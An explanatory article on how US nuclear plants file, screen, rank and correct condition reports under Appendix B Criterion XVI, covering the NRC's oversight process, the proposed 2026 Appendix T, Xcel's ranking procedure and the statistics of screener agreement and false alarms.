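# Corrective action programs and the screening of condition reports at nuclear plants

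## What is a corrective action program?

A corrective action program is the system a nuclear power plant uses to record problems, rank them by importance, investigate some of them, fix them and track the fixes. The licensee, the company licensed to operate the plant and responsible for its safety, runs the program with its own staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects it. The NRC's *Corrective Action Program*, a short definition for the public, emphasizes judging each problem's importance to safety, setting priorities, and tracking every problem until it is corrected.

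Federal rules require licensees to find and correct "conditions adverse to quality" promptly. This is the legal term for failures, deficiencies and deviations. Plants record a wider range of problems, from a cracked sidewalk to conditions that could make the plant unsafe to operate, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a note from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Most plants call each entry a condition report, and all entries go into the same system.

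### From filing to closure

Suppose an operator on rounds finds water beading on a valve stem and dripping slowly to the floor. Nothing has broken, and the pump next to the valve runs normally. The details of what happens next, and the names of the committees involved, vary from plant to plant. Much of the detail below comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Corrective Action Program Benchmarking Report* (2000), a study of six plants carried out with the help of specialists from 13 utilities. The plants were chosen for their good reputation in corrective action, so the report describes how the better programs of that time worked.

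The operator opens the plant's database and writes a few sentences on which valve is leaking, where it is and how fast it drips. Filing is usually easy. At Millstone, in Connecticut, workers could file from anywhere on the site after the plant moved from paper to an electronic form in February 2000. The operator's supervisor reads the entry early on to check its accuracy and make a first assessment of its severity. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, describes these as the usual purposes of the supervisor's review.

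The report next goes to the control room, where the shift manager, the senior licensed operator in charge of the crew, has to judge whether the valve and the system around it can still perform their safety function. The plant also has to check whether it must report the condition to the NRC. The shift manager can quickly dismiss a drip on a line that heats an office, but may need an engineer's opinion on the same drip on a line that would cool the reactor in an emergency. At Millstone, qualified screeners reviewed every report for both issues, and for hazards to workers, within 24 hours. At Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, front-line supervisors made the first check and passed the reports that needed a fuller answer to the operations department.

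This early check protects against leaving a disabled safety system in service while a report waits for a meeting, but it works only if the report reaches the licensed operators on shift. In 2016, NRC inspectors at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant, found problems that needed this evaluation but had bypassed those operators.

Within a day or a few days, the report reaches the screening committee, which decides its significance level, its owner and how deeply it will be investigated. At one plant in EPRI's survey, a group of five or six people met four times a week, with input from 20 to 30 others, and a management team met three times a week to review the group's results. That plant produced about 9,000 reports a year, or about 43 per meeting of the group. At that rate, a committee can discuss only a few reports at length and has to rely on preparation for the rest. Millstone's review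 team met daily, and its members received the reports in advance and had to be familiar with those that affected their departments. At Calvert Cliffs, a mixed group, mostly staff rather than managers, set the significance level and checked the earlier operability decisions. The site's managers then saw a list of the significant reports at their morning meeting.

The committee would probably rank the weeping valve low and assign it to mechanical maintenance. Choosing the right owner can be difficult. One utility in the EPRI survey had about 325 groups to choose from, and EPRI says that reports often go to the wrong group and that departments are used to passing them along. Large plants therefore have coordinators within their departments. Millstone had about 22, some full-time, who met every two weeks to keep their practice consistent. Entergy, which operates several nuclear plants, advertises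 for specialists to train such coordinators and administer the review groups and boards.

For this valve, the only investigation may be a mechanic's look at the packing, the material that seals the stem. A more significant report would get an apparent cause evaluation, a short inquiry that identifies a likely cause from the available evidence. The most serious reports get a root cause evaluation, which looks for the causes whose removal would keep the problem from recurring. Senior staff take part in these evaluations. At McGuire, in North Carolina, a manager sponsored each one from start to finish and briefed its leader in writing on scope and resources, and the site vice president chaired the board that reviewed the result. Millstone graded each root cause report and sent it to senior managers only if it scored at least 80 percent.

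Correction time depends on the significance level and the hardware. A mechanic may tighten the packing the same week. If the repair requires shutting down the reactor, the work order can wait for the next refueling outage, which happens only every 18 to 24 months. Old reports pile up unless someone with authority keeps asking about them. McGuire's vice president chaired a periodic meeting on the oldest open reports, and Braidwood, in Illinois, had a very low tolerance for missed or extended due dates.

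A reviewer, usually at the first screening, attaches trend codes, which are standard labels for the kind of equipment, task or human error involved. Analysts later count the codes to see whether problems such as valve leaks are rising. The plant closes many minor reports "to trend", with no action beyond the coding. The valve's report closes when maintenance records the repair. As a rule, only the top class of reports gets a follow-up review. At Millstone, the department that owned the problem had to check about six months after the fix whether it had worked. Closure is another point at which the records can fail to match the state of the plant. The NRC team at Arkansas Nuclear One found reports that staff had closed without completing the specified actions.

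### How many reports, and why so many

The Nuclear Energy Institute estimates that a typical US plant may log 10,000 or more entries a year. Besides the plant with about 9,000 a year, or roughly one an hour, EPRI surveyed a utility that handled about 20,000, possibly across more than one plant. Idaho National Laboratory, the Department of Energy's main nuclear energy laboratory, says in an awards entry, R&D World's *Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries (MIRACLE)*, that dozens of people review hundreds of reports at each plant every week. Two hundred a week would be a little over 10,000 a year.

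Few of these entries reach the NRC as formal reports, and the plant largely decides what happens to the rest. Licensees must send the agency a licensee event report after certain kinds of event. Hunter (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*, counted 138 of these reports nationwide in 2023. NRC analysts set aside 119 at the first screening and studied 19 as potential precursors, which are events that could have led to a serious accident if other things had also failed. If the country's roughly 54 plant sites each logged 10,000 entries that year, there was about one licensee event report for every 4,000 entries.

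Reading them all is expensive, but estimates of the cost differ. The plant with 9,000 reports spent $1.01 million a year on screening, or about $112 a report, before it began using software to help. If 54 sites each spent that much, the total would be a little over $50 million a year. But Idaho researchers, in the LWRS Program's *LWRS Newsletter* (2022), put the industry's cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. (The program is a federal research effort to keep existing reactors running.) The larger sum may also cover the follow-up meetings and evaluations that the researchers describe. Both sources have an interest in a high number, because the Idaho team was presenting its own screening software and Nuclearn, a contractor that sells such software, wrote EPRI's report.

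Plants mostly ask workers to report even problems that seem minor, although limiting reports to important problems would reduce the volume. *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report*, from Idaho National Laboratory, describes filing as both an opportunity and a responsibility for employees. The main reason for reporting so widely is that the person who finds a leak can rarely judge how serious it is. Worn packing and a cracked valve body can both leave a puddle, and it takes someone with drawings, maintenance history and knowledge of the system to tell which one matters. Small reports can also reveal a pattern when they are considered together. Six leaking valves of the same make in a year suggest a bad batch of packing or a mechanic with the wrong instructions, but nobody will see that if five of the six operators don't file reports. The benchmarking team noted that repeat problems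 were easy to recognize at Millstone because the same people came to the review meeting day after day.

Accepting trivial reports can also help keep workers in the habit of reporting. A worker who hears that a report was a waste of time may withhold the next one, which may be serious. The better programs in the Nuclear Energy Institute's study therefore encouraged workers to report even trivial problems. Calvert Cliffs ran a "Catch of the Week" award, and the study team listed prompt feedback to the person who filed a report among the features that the good programs shared. An inspection procedure from the NRC (2013) similarly told inspectors to verify that plants were identifying problems "at an appropriate threshold".

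Because the threshold for reporting is low, most reports are minor. EPRI gives the usual split by severity as 80 percent in the lowest class, 19 percent in the middle and 1 percent at the top. At one large utility, the three significant classes made up less than 1 percent of some 410,000 reports filed since 2017. These shares reflect the screeners' decisions and don't independently measure how many reports described something serious. A committee that habitually ranked reports too low would produce the same figures. Still, nobody doubts that most reports are minor. A plant that receives 9,000 reports a year cannot investigate them all in depth, so it has to rank them. At the 1 percent rate, its screeners would pick about 90 reports a year for the top class, each from a short written description.

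### Two ways to be wrong

Screeners can assign too little effort to a serious report or too much to a trivial one. If the weeping valve has a crack and the committee codes it as worn packing, the valve may fail when the plant needs it. If the packing is merely worn and the committee orders a root cause evaluation, engineers will spend time on a part that a mechanic could have tightened in minutes. According to EPRI, too little effort leads to repeat events, degraded or failed equipment, and undetected human errors, while too much mainly wastes labor.

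Over-investigation is also easier to notice than under-investigation, so plants hear more about it. When a team investigates a trivial problem, it finds little, and managers can see the hours it used. When a committee closes a serious report to trend, nobody investigates, and the mistake may surface only if the equipment fails, an inspector chooses that report, or a later reviewer spots a pattern.

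Ranking reports high when in doubt works up to a point, since a missed safety problem can do far more harm than a wasted week. But the same engineers and mechanics handle both kinds of report, so time spent on worn packing is taken from other work. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC team traced backlogs in the program to limited resources, and the backlogs delayed corrections. McGuire, by contrast, had cut back on low-value apparent cause evaluations and carried out extra root cause evaluations of problems that were not significant under the rules but that managers wanted to stop for good.

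Some of the error comes from inconsistency. The Nuclear Energy Institute acknowledges that the review of an entry may vary with the reviewers' experience and familiarity with the issue. The Idaho researchers describe five to ten people reading each report, and warn that this subjective process always leaves a chance that reviewers will overlook or underestimate something. Neither source reports how often this happens.

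### Colors and columns

The NRC grades plants rather than individual condition reports, and has done so through the Reactor Oversight Process since April 2, 2000. According to the *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), critics in the industry, Congress and the public had complained that the methods it replaced, a periodic scorecard and a "watch list" of troubled plants, were subjective and unpredictable. The NRC now uses performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns relative to the hours a reactor has run, and inspection findings, which are failures in the licensee's performance that inspectors judge to be more than minor.

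A finding is something the licensee did badly, and the NRC gives it a color for its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. Indicators use the same colors. The colors are easy to confuse with the separate significance levels that the licensee assigns to its own reports.

The results feed the Action Matrix, the NRC's five-column table of plant performance levels and the range of agency responses to each. A plant in Column 1 gets the baseline inspections that every plant gets. Oversight increases with each column, and a reactor in Column 5 must shut down. For 2025, NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 and the other five in Column 2.

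When a team of 27 inspectors arrived at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2016, the plant was in Column 4 after Yellow findings over a dropped generator part and flood protection. One weakness in its corrective action program was that staff had not always given condition reports the right significance level, so they did not understand some problems well enough to fix them.

The NRC's commissioners had foreseen this kind of trouble when they approved the new process in 1999. They asked their staff to make sure it could handle the breakdown of an entire corrective action program, and to consider how to treat problems that licensees found themselves without discouraging them from looking. They also told the staff to stop studying whether the agency could build a system to analyze the combined risk of many small problems, which left that analysis mostly to the plants.

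## What must a plant correct by law?

The legal duty behind a corrective action program comes from the three sentences of Criterion XVI, one of 18 quality assurance criteria in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. Most US reactors hold their licenses under this part of the federal code. The appendix defines quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that equipment will perform satisfactorily in service.

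The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, added the appendix in June 1970. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, plants had grown more complex during the 1960s and the consequences of failure more severe, and incidents and near misses had shown the need for formal programs to prevent errors in design, fabrication and construction. The wording still reflects that concern with building plants. Most duties fall on "the applicant", the company asking for a license, although the appendix also covers operation, maintenance, repair and refueling. Commenters have complained to the NRC that the text has had no substantive update since 1970.

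### Two duties

The first sentence of Criterion XVI requires a licensee to have measures to assure that conditions adverse to quality are "promptly identified and corrected". Its examples are failures, malfunctions, deficiencies, deviations, defective material and equipment, and nonconformances (items that don't meet their specifications). The list begins with "such as", so other kinds of problem can count too, and the criterion sets no minimum size. If the weeping valve is on an emergency cooling line and its specification allows no leakage, even a very slow drip is a condition adverse to quality.

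"Promptly" applies to identifying defects as well as correcting them. On a plain reading, a licensee can fall short by leaving a known defect uncorrected for too long, or by overlooking for years a defect it had the means to find, even if it repairs that defect on the day of discovery.

The duty to correct has no exception for minor conditions, so it limits which reports a plant may close to trend. Closing a report to trend means coding it for later counting, which doesn't correct the condition. Read literally, the criterion allows this only if somebody has already fixed the condition or if it was never adverse to quality. Someone therefore has to decide whether a condition is adverse to quality before the screening committee decides how important it is.

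The second sentence also requires the licensee to determine the cause of significant conditions adverse to quality and take corrective action "to preclude repetition". The third sentence requires it to document the condition, the cause and the action, and report them to "appropriate levels of management", meaning the licensee's own management. Separate rules cover licensee event reports, which go to the NRC.

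If a valve leak is an ordinary condition, a mechanic can satisfy Criterion XVI by tightening the valve's packing. If the leak is significant, the plant must also find out why the packing failed, change whatever allowed it to fail, and give managers a written account. Criterion XVI refers only to "the cause" and specifies no method for finding it. In 2017, the industry and the NRC still disagreed about whether a significant condition always requires a full root cause evaluation.

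The duty to preclude repetition is demanding because no licensee can be sure that a problem will never return. Whether a later problem counts as a repetition depends largely on how the licensee described the first one. If one valve leaks and the next valve leaks a year later, the second leak looks like a new condition when the record describes only a leak at the first valve, but it is a repetition, and suggests that the first correction failed, when the record describes packing that mechanics installed wrongly. The licensee's own staff usually write the description, and a narrow one makes the duty easier to meet on paper.

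### What "promptly" and "significant" mean

Appendix B does not define "promptly" or "significant". Its closest guidance is in Criterion II, which requires the quality assurance program to control activities that affect equipment "to an extent consistent with their importance to safety". This supports acting faster on a pump that cools the reactor than on a less important gauge, and reserving the significant class for conditions with serious implications for safety. But it sets no number of days and no threshold of harm.

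The licensee first fills the gap by setting its own significance levels, with deadlines for each, in its procedures. These levels need not match the two legal classes. NRC inspectors later judge individual decisions, as they did at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2016.

Open wording is useful because a fixed deadline of, say, 30 days would be far too long for some defects in a reactor's emergency systems and needlessly short for a worn label. It also lets the NRC object to a delay that the rule's writers did not foresee.

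The weakness is that the licensee itself decides which conditions are "significant" and so trigger its more expensive duty. If it wrongly classifies a significant condition as ordinary and repairs the equipment, it has no evident obligation under Criterion XVI to look for a cause or tell senior managers. An inspector who later samples the record finds a prompt repair and may see nothing wrong.

Other parts of the appendix offer some protection against this. Criterion I requires that people who perform quality assurance functions have enough authority and organizational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that they were carried out. It also requires enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The quality assurance plan for Fermi 3, a reactor proposed in Michigan, gave quality assurance staff the authority and duty to stop work that didn't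 follow approved procedures or might endanger safety. Criterion XVIII requires periodic audits by trained people who have no direct responsibility for the areas they audit. But Criterion XVI doesn't specify who may screen reports or how independent they must be.

### Which equipment and which companies

Appendix B covers structures, systems and components that prevent or limit the consequences of postulated accidents that could pose an undue risk to the public. The industry calls this equipment safety-related. The requirements apply to every activity that affects its safety functions, including design, purchasing, installation, testing and repair. Criterion XVI therefore may apply to a drip from an emergency cooling line, but it does not apply to the same drip from an office heating line.

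Some equipment is important to safety but not safety-related. According to the NRC, a separate rule, General Design Criterion 1 in Appendix A, imposes quality requirements on this equipment in proportion to its importance. Criterion XVI doesn't require the licensee to repair a cracked sidewalk, though the crack goes into the same database and the licensee may have good reasons to do so.

The licensing rules make the appendix binding. A company applying to build or operate a reactor must describe how its quality assurance program meets the 18 criteria, and once licensed, it must carry out that program. This applies under Part 50; Part 52, which allows a combined license for construction and operation; and Part 53, a newer route for a wider range of reactor types. Under all three, Criterion XVI therefore governs the correction of problems in safety-related equipment.

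A licensee can hand quality assurance work to contractors, but it remains responsible for that work. Where necessary, its purchasing documents must require suppliers to have quality programs consistent with the appendix. A company that makes valves for a reactor may therefore need its own corrective action program.

The NRC inspects suppliers as well as plants. It can issue a notice of violation for a breach of a legal requirement, or a notice of nonconformance when a supplier fails to meet a quality commitment to its customers. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections of suppliers and new-reactor applicants that led to either kind of notice under Criterion XVI. It has 37 entries for 2012 through 2015 and 13 from the start of 2020 to August 2024. Many of the earlier inspections were of companies supplying parts for the AP1000,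 a new Westinghouse reactor design, and the list doesn't give the total number of inspections, so the drop doesn't show that suppliers became better at correcting problems.

The recipients include makers of valves, batteries and welding materials, as well as ANSYS, which develops engineering software. Some appear more than once. Ametek Solidstate Controls, which supplies backup power equipment, for example, has entries in 2013, 2017 and 2020. The entries identify the inspections but not the breaches, so it is unclear whether the same problem recurred or the inspectors found three different ones.

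### The optional appendix proposed in 2026

In July 2026, the NRC proposed an alternative to Appendix B for some future plants. The proposal was part of a package responding to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's rules in May 2025. The package is just over 550 pages long, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

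The NRC cites commenters who find the old appendix too prescriptive for low-risk work and say it doesn't cover software and other digital technology. They add that suppliers outside the nuclear industry don't know it and that it doesn't match international standards. The complaint that it is too prescriptive is only partly fair, because Criterion II already ties the degree of control to importance for safety. But safety-related equipment is still subject to all 18 criteria.

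The new text, Appendix T, has 11 criteria. The NRC based it on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for companies that supply the nuclear industry. Corrective action no longer has its own criterion and is part of Criterion 3, "Quality Improvement". As the NRC describes it, applicants would need a process to identify and control issues and failures that could harm quality, safety or compliance with the rules. Their corrective actions would have to include steps to prevent recurrence, and they would need a way to continually improve the program. Criterion 5, on work processes, would also cover reports of nonconforming items and structured methods for corrective and preventive action.

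In this description, the NRC drops the two legal classes and applies the prevention of recurrence to issues in general. Taken literally, this would be a much heavier duty than the present one, because a plant would have to keep every leaking valve from leaking again. In practice, the applicant would probably lighten it through the "graded approach" that Appendix T requires, which means stricter treatment for equipment that matters more to safety. Each company would then draw the line between serious and minor problems in its own quality management system, the document that sets out its processes and responsibilities. The NRC would review and approve that document, and would have to approve any later change before it took effect.

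The NRC's account of Criterion 3 also omits three elements of Criterion XVI: prompt correction, determination of the cause and a report to management. The industry standard that each applicant would have to select, or the company's own procedures, could still require them. The agency does expect users of Appendix T to have a way to find and promptly correct any shortfall in reliability compared with the first plant of the same design. But duties set in approved company documents are less uniform than those set in regulation, and an inspector would have to know what each company had promised.

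Few plants could use the new appendix at first. An applicant would have to be building a later copy of a design already built and operated, and would have to name the original plant. The copy could not differ from the original in ways that changed the classification, design, manufacture, construction or operation of the equipment identified in the original plant's licensing documents. The application would also have to include procedures for implementing Appendix T. The proposal offers this choice to applicants for new permits and licenses, and reactors now running would stay under Criterion XVI, although the NRC (2026) wrote more broadly in its press release that "licensees" could opt for the new framework.

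Suppliers could see a larger change. The NRC expects that under Appendix T it may no longer need to oversee companies that supply applicants whose programs are approved, since it would already have checked the design and manufacturing methods at the original plant. This would mean fewer inspections of the kind that led to the Criterion XVI notices to suppliers. Checking the original plant's parts can show that a manufacturing method works, but not whether a supplier will deal properly with a defect that appears years later.

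The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC's commissioners, found in a July 24 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), that Appendix T could adequately replace Appendix B. NRC staff had told the committee that they had compared the two texts and that Appendix T supported every attribute of quality in Appendix B. The committee suggested opening Appendix T to the first plants of a new design as well, partly so that suppliers wouldn't have to run different quality programs for the first plant and its copies.

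The ACRS also found the draft inconsistent about whether Appendix T applies to equipment that is important for safety but not formally safety-related. The duty to correct problems with that equipment would depend on the answer. The committee's comments on quality assurance did not address corrective action directly. Commenting on the whole package, the committee warned that the breadth and speed of the changes could produce contradictions, and that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities.

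Public comments on the proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and the NRC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. By then it had completed at least two other rules under the same executive order, neither of which replaces Appendix B. One lets developers use results from federal demonstration reactors in commercial applications. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called it the first major reactor rule change finalized under the order. Another streamlined contested licensing hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

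## How are reports ranked?

Because Appendix B doesn't define "significant", each licensee has to write its own test for ranking reports. Xcel Energy used one procedure for its two Minnesota plants, Monticello and Prairie Island. The version in force in October 2014 is public because a licensing engineer at Prairie Island attached it to an email to the NRC about radiation readings at the plant's spent fuel store (Chesnutt, 2014, *Follow-up Discussion Regarding Trends in ISFSI Dose Rates*). The procedure predates the industry's 2017 ranking matrix, but it lays out the screeners' reasoning step by step.

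### Four levels at Xcel

| Level | Consequence and chance of recurrence | Examples | Investigation | Time allowed | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High consequence with a high or medium chance of recurrence, or medium consequence with a high chance | Unplanned shutdown; damage to irradiated fuel; death on site | Root cause evaluation by default | 30 days | Performance Assessment Review Board |
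| B | High consequence with a low chance, or medium consequence with a medium or low chance | Failure of safety-related equipment; late safety test; recordable injury | Apparent cause evaluation or a similar study of the equipment; less if the cause is known | 30 days | For an apparent cause evaluation, a manager, then a senior manager |
| C | Low consequence, whatever the chance | Drawing error that affects operations; failed chemistry instrument; significant near miss | Condition evaluation, or only a correction | 30 days | A supervisor, then a general supervisor or higher |
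| D | No consequence | Drawing error that doesn't affect operations; lateness for training; first aid | None: correct the problem or close to trend | None set | No approval needed |

A report's level limits how deeply anyone may investigate it. Xcel treated a root cause evaluation below level A, or an apparent cause evaluation below level B, as an "inappropriate combination" and probably a mistake. An engineer who suspected a deeper problem behind a C report therefore had to get its level raised first. In a condition evaluation, the evaluator only confirmed that a problem existed and decided how to fix it. An evaluator who found a larger problem that needed a search for causes had to file a new report. Below level B, Xcel therefore mostly fixed problems without formally asking why they had happened.

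Xcel generally allowed 60 days for a corrective action at level A or B and 90 days at level C. Actions to keep a serious problem from recurring were due as soon as practical.

Level D work was not under the same pressure, because Xcel left it out of every indicator that measured the size or age of the backlog. A manager with too many open reports therefore had a reason to prefer a D ranking. Xcel reserved Level D for conditions not adverse to quality, so it could lawfully close these reports to trend. But one of its examples was an engineering calculation error with no impact on what the equipment can do, and ranking such an error D is safe only if someone has correctly judged that it has no impact.

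The procedure gives no figures for how many reports fell at each level. EPRI's usual split of 80, 19 and 1 percent has three classes, so it doesn't match the four lettered levels exactly. Its lowest class, like level D, is usually for problems unrelated to safety.

### What the committee weighs

Each Xcel site's screening committee met at least three times a week. It needed members from operations, maintenance, engineering and two other departments, and one member was to hold, or have held, a senior reactor operator's license. Staff from the company's independent oversight group didn't count toward the quorum. The chair, normally the manager in charge of performance assessment, made the final decision on a ranking, even if the other members disagreed.

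Ranking reports was one of 22 functions in the committee's charter. Others included checking operability decisions, naming owners, spotting possible trends and looking through recent work requests for problems that should have been condition reports. EPRI describes severity as the field that usually takes the most effort and discussion.

In the Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *Corrective Action Processes for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2009), screeners start with the legal classes. They decide whether a condition is adverse to quality, and then whether it is significant. Xcel's committee recorded whether a condition was legally significant, but it chose the report's level by weighing risk.

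Committee members began with the actual or potential consequences of the problem. Xcel told them to consider what they didn't know about it and how severe the "unrealized" consequences could be. For example, a backup pump that fails during a routine test harms nobody, but it might also have failed in an emergency, and the committee was supposed to consider that when ranking the failure.

They then estimated how likely the problem was to recur if nobody acted before the investigation ended. This estimate could move a report between A and B, but not out of C, because low-consequence problems were always ranked C. A small fault could recur ten times and be ranked C each time, unless somebody noticed the pattern and reported it as a separate problem.

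Potential consequences are hard to judge because someone has to imagine an accident that didn't happen. Xcel's examples may have made this harder. Most of the level A examples describe something that had already gone wrong, such as an unplanned shutdown or a significant fire, or a poor grade from the NRC. "Significant safety or human performance near misses" appear under level C, but the matrix would put some of them at A or B because they could have ended much worse. Xcel warned that the examples were not requirements, but a committee with dozens of reports to rank may find it quicker to match each one to an example than to think through what might have happened.

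Uncertainty affected the depth of the investigation, not the report's level. The committee asked whether it knew the cause and whether it knew the fix, and answered "yes", "partial" or "no" to each. A level B report got an apparent cause evaluation, or the equipment version of one, if the committee knew neither (high uncertainty), and only a condition evaluation if it knew both (low uncertainty).

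The same drip from a weeping valve can be ranked differently depending on what the committee knows about its cause. Suppose the valve is on an emergency cooling line. If a mechanic has already seen that the packing is worn, the committee might choose medium for both consequence and recurrence, which makes the report a B. Because the committee knows the cause and the fix, it orders a condition evaluation. If nobody has found where the water is coming from, the valve body may be cracked. The potential consequence is then high, and a crack left alone is likely to get worse, so the report becomes an A and gets a root cause evaluation.

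It makes sense to put less effort into investigating problems that people already understand. But if the committee is confident about the wrong cause, it will order a shallow investigation, which is less likely to expose the mistake. Xcel tried to prevent this by accepting a cause as known only if it was simple and verified, a standard that should be hard to meet for a report filed the day before.

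### Thin and misleading reports

Screeners usually rank a report from its written description, without having inspected the equipment. Xcel wanted workers to file before the end of the shift, and within 24 hours at the latest, so they often had little time to investigate first. They had to name the item affected, explain how it fell short of what was expected, and list any actual or potential consequences. They could suggest a cause and a remedy, but had to leave out opinions that the facts didn't support.

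Some reports leave out details needed to rank them. "Water on floor near pump" could mean a leaking cooling line or a spilled bucket. Xcel's committee had to return such reports to the supervisor who had approved them to get the missing details. This delays the ranking, and it works only if a committee member notices that something is missing. Misleading reports are harder to catch. "Packing leak" looks complete even if nobody has examined the valve body, and it states a cause and implies a fix as well as describing the symptom.

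Xcel let supervisors add notes to a report, but they could change the filer's words only if the filer agreed. That made it harder for a supervisor to tone down an awkward report. The committee could label a report "well documented" if it met six conditions, including a clear account of the defect, the standard it breached and the consequences.

When two reports described similar problems, the committee could close one into the other and keep the higher of the two levels. This avoids duplicate work, but it can hide a separate fault with a similar description.

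Xcel had a keyword for conditions that are worrying because nobody can explain them. Its example was rust on air filters at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where severe corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid went unnoticed. A worker who finds unexplained rust has no clear consequence to write down, so a system that ranks reports by consequence can easily rank this one too low. The keyword made such reports easier to find later, but Chesnutt's copy of the procedure doesn't link the keyword to any level, so the committee could call a condition unexplained and still rank it C.

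### Do screeners agree?

No published study appears to measure how often two committees would give the same report the same level. EPRI warns that past decisions in plant databases contain many inaccuracies and inconsistencies, especially near the boundaries between classes. A patent document, *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities*, claims that subjective review can lead to "significant variation" in how a plant handles reports of the same issue. Both documents promote screening software, which creates an incentive to make human screeners look inconsistent. Still, some disagreement seems inevitable when screeners must choose between "medium" and "low" and the procedure defines neither with numbers.

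Researchers could measure how consistently committees rank reports by giving several committees the same few hundred reports and comparing the levels they chose without conferring. They would have to interpret the result carefully, because most reports are minor and screeners will often agree by chance. If two people assign levels at random, each putting 80 percent of reports in the lowest class, 19 percent in the middle and 1 percent at the top, they will agree on about 68 percent of them (0.80² + 0.19² + 0.01² = 0.676).

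Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two screeners agreed on 90 percent of reports and chance alone would produce 67.6 percent agreement, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.676) / (1 − 0.676), or about 0.69.

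Two screeners can have high overall agreement and still disagree completely about which reports matter most. If each picks 100 of 10,000 reports for the top class and they choose none of the same ones, they can still agree on 98 percent of the total. A useful study would therefore have to report agreement on the top class separately.

Fixed triggers are one way to make screeners more consistent. The NIST Center for Neutron Research (NCNR), which runs a research reactor in Maryland, adopted them when it rebuilt its program after an incident. The program has four levels, which NCNR aimed to assign by set triggers "with as little subjectivity as is possible". Screeners who apply a trigger such as "any unplanned shutdown" will all reach the same ranking, but a trigger can't catch a problem that its author didn't foresee. Xcel instead told screeners to consider the unique circumstances of each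 problem. NCNR gave no figures on whether its triggers had made ranking more consistent. It listed a glut of early entries and differing opinions about the program's purpose as threats to the system.

### Rare problems and false alarms

Consistent screeners would still produce many false alarms, because serious reports are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant receives 10,000 reports a year and that 20 of them describe something serious. If the committee flags 90 percent of the serious reports for a full investigation and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, it catches 18 serious reports, passes two as minor, and flags about 200 reports that aren't serious. Only about one in 12 flagged reports is serious.

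The committee can change its threshold, but every choice has a cost:

| Threshold | Serious reports caught | Serious reports missed | False alarms | Total flagged | Serious share of flagged reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 14 | 6 | 50 | 64 | 22% |
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 18 | 2 | 200 | 218 | 8% |
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 518 | 4% |

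As the threshold is loosened, each additional serious report takes more investigations to find. Moving from the tighter threshold to the original one finds four more serious reports for 154 more investigations, or about 39 each. Moving from the original to the looser threshold finds only one more for 300 more investigations. If each investigation takes 40 hours, finding that one report takes 12,000 hours, roughly a year's work for six people. That effort may be justified if the report concerns a cracked valve on an emergency cooling line, but it's much harder to justify for a fault that would only interrupt power production for a day.

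A plant's capacity to investigate can act as a second threshold. Suppose the plant has staff for only 100 full investigations. If it chose 100 of the 218 flagged reports at random, it would investigate about eight of the 18 serious ones and drop the other ten. A real plant would choose more carefully, but it would have to rank the flagged reports again, probably from the same short descriptions.

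Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a committee's performance. With the original threshold, the committee ranks 98 percent of reports correctly, but a committee that flagged nothing would be right 99.8 percent of the time and miss every serious report.

In practice, nobody knows that the number of serious reports is 20, and random sampling is a weak way to find out. With the original threshold, 9,782 reports remain unflagged and two of them are serious. An auditor who rereads 500 of these at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding neither. With the tighter threshold, six serious reports remain unflagged, and the chance of finding none is still about 73 percent. An audit that finds no serious reports is therefore weak evidence of which threshold the committee is using. Auditors are more likely to find serious reports if they concentrate on certain kinds, such as reports of unexplained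 conditions or repeated faults in emergency equipment.

### Correcting a wrong rank

An independent second review can help a great deal. Suppose a second committee in the invented plant reads all 10,000 reports as accurately as the first, and the plant investigates whatever either committee flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two committees will together miss 1 percent of the serious reports, or one every five years, and flag about 415 reports. Both numbers are lower than if a single committee loosened its threshold. But when both committees read the same text, their mistakes are usually related. If a report calls a crack a packing leak, the second committee will probably believe it too.

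The plants in the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2000 study sought other views in several ways. At Calvert Cliffs, a management board chaired by the plant's general manager met weekly, oversaw the program and strongly encouraged dissent. Braidwood's managers and oversight staff discussed the classification of reports in a daily call with the company's other plants. People at those plants might recognize a fault that Braidwood's staff had played down. McGuire sent managers a daily list of reports with the significant ones in bold type.

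If the managers doing the second review see only the reports already ranked as significant, they can spot a trivial one among them, but they can't correct the ranking of a serious one that was put in the lowest class. A list like McGuire's makes that correction possible, if somebody reads the entries that aren't in bold.

Xcel also had rules for raising a report's level when new facts came in. One concerned the Maintenance Rule, a federal requirement to monitor whether maintenance keeps important equipment working. If a report described a possible failure under this rule, the committee had to rank it at least C and order an evaluation within seven days. If the evaluation confirmed the failure, the report went back to the committee for an upgrade.

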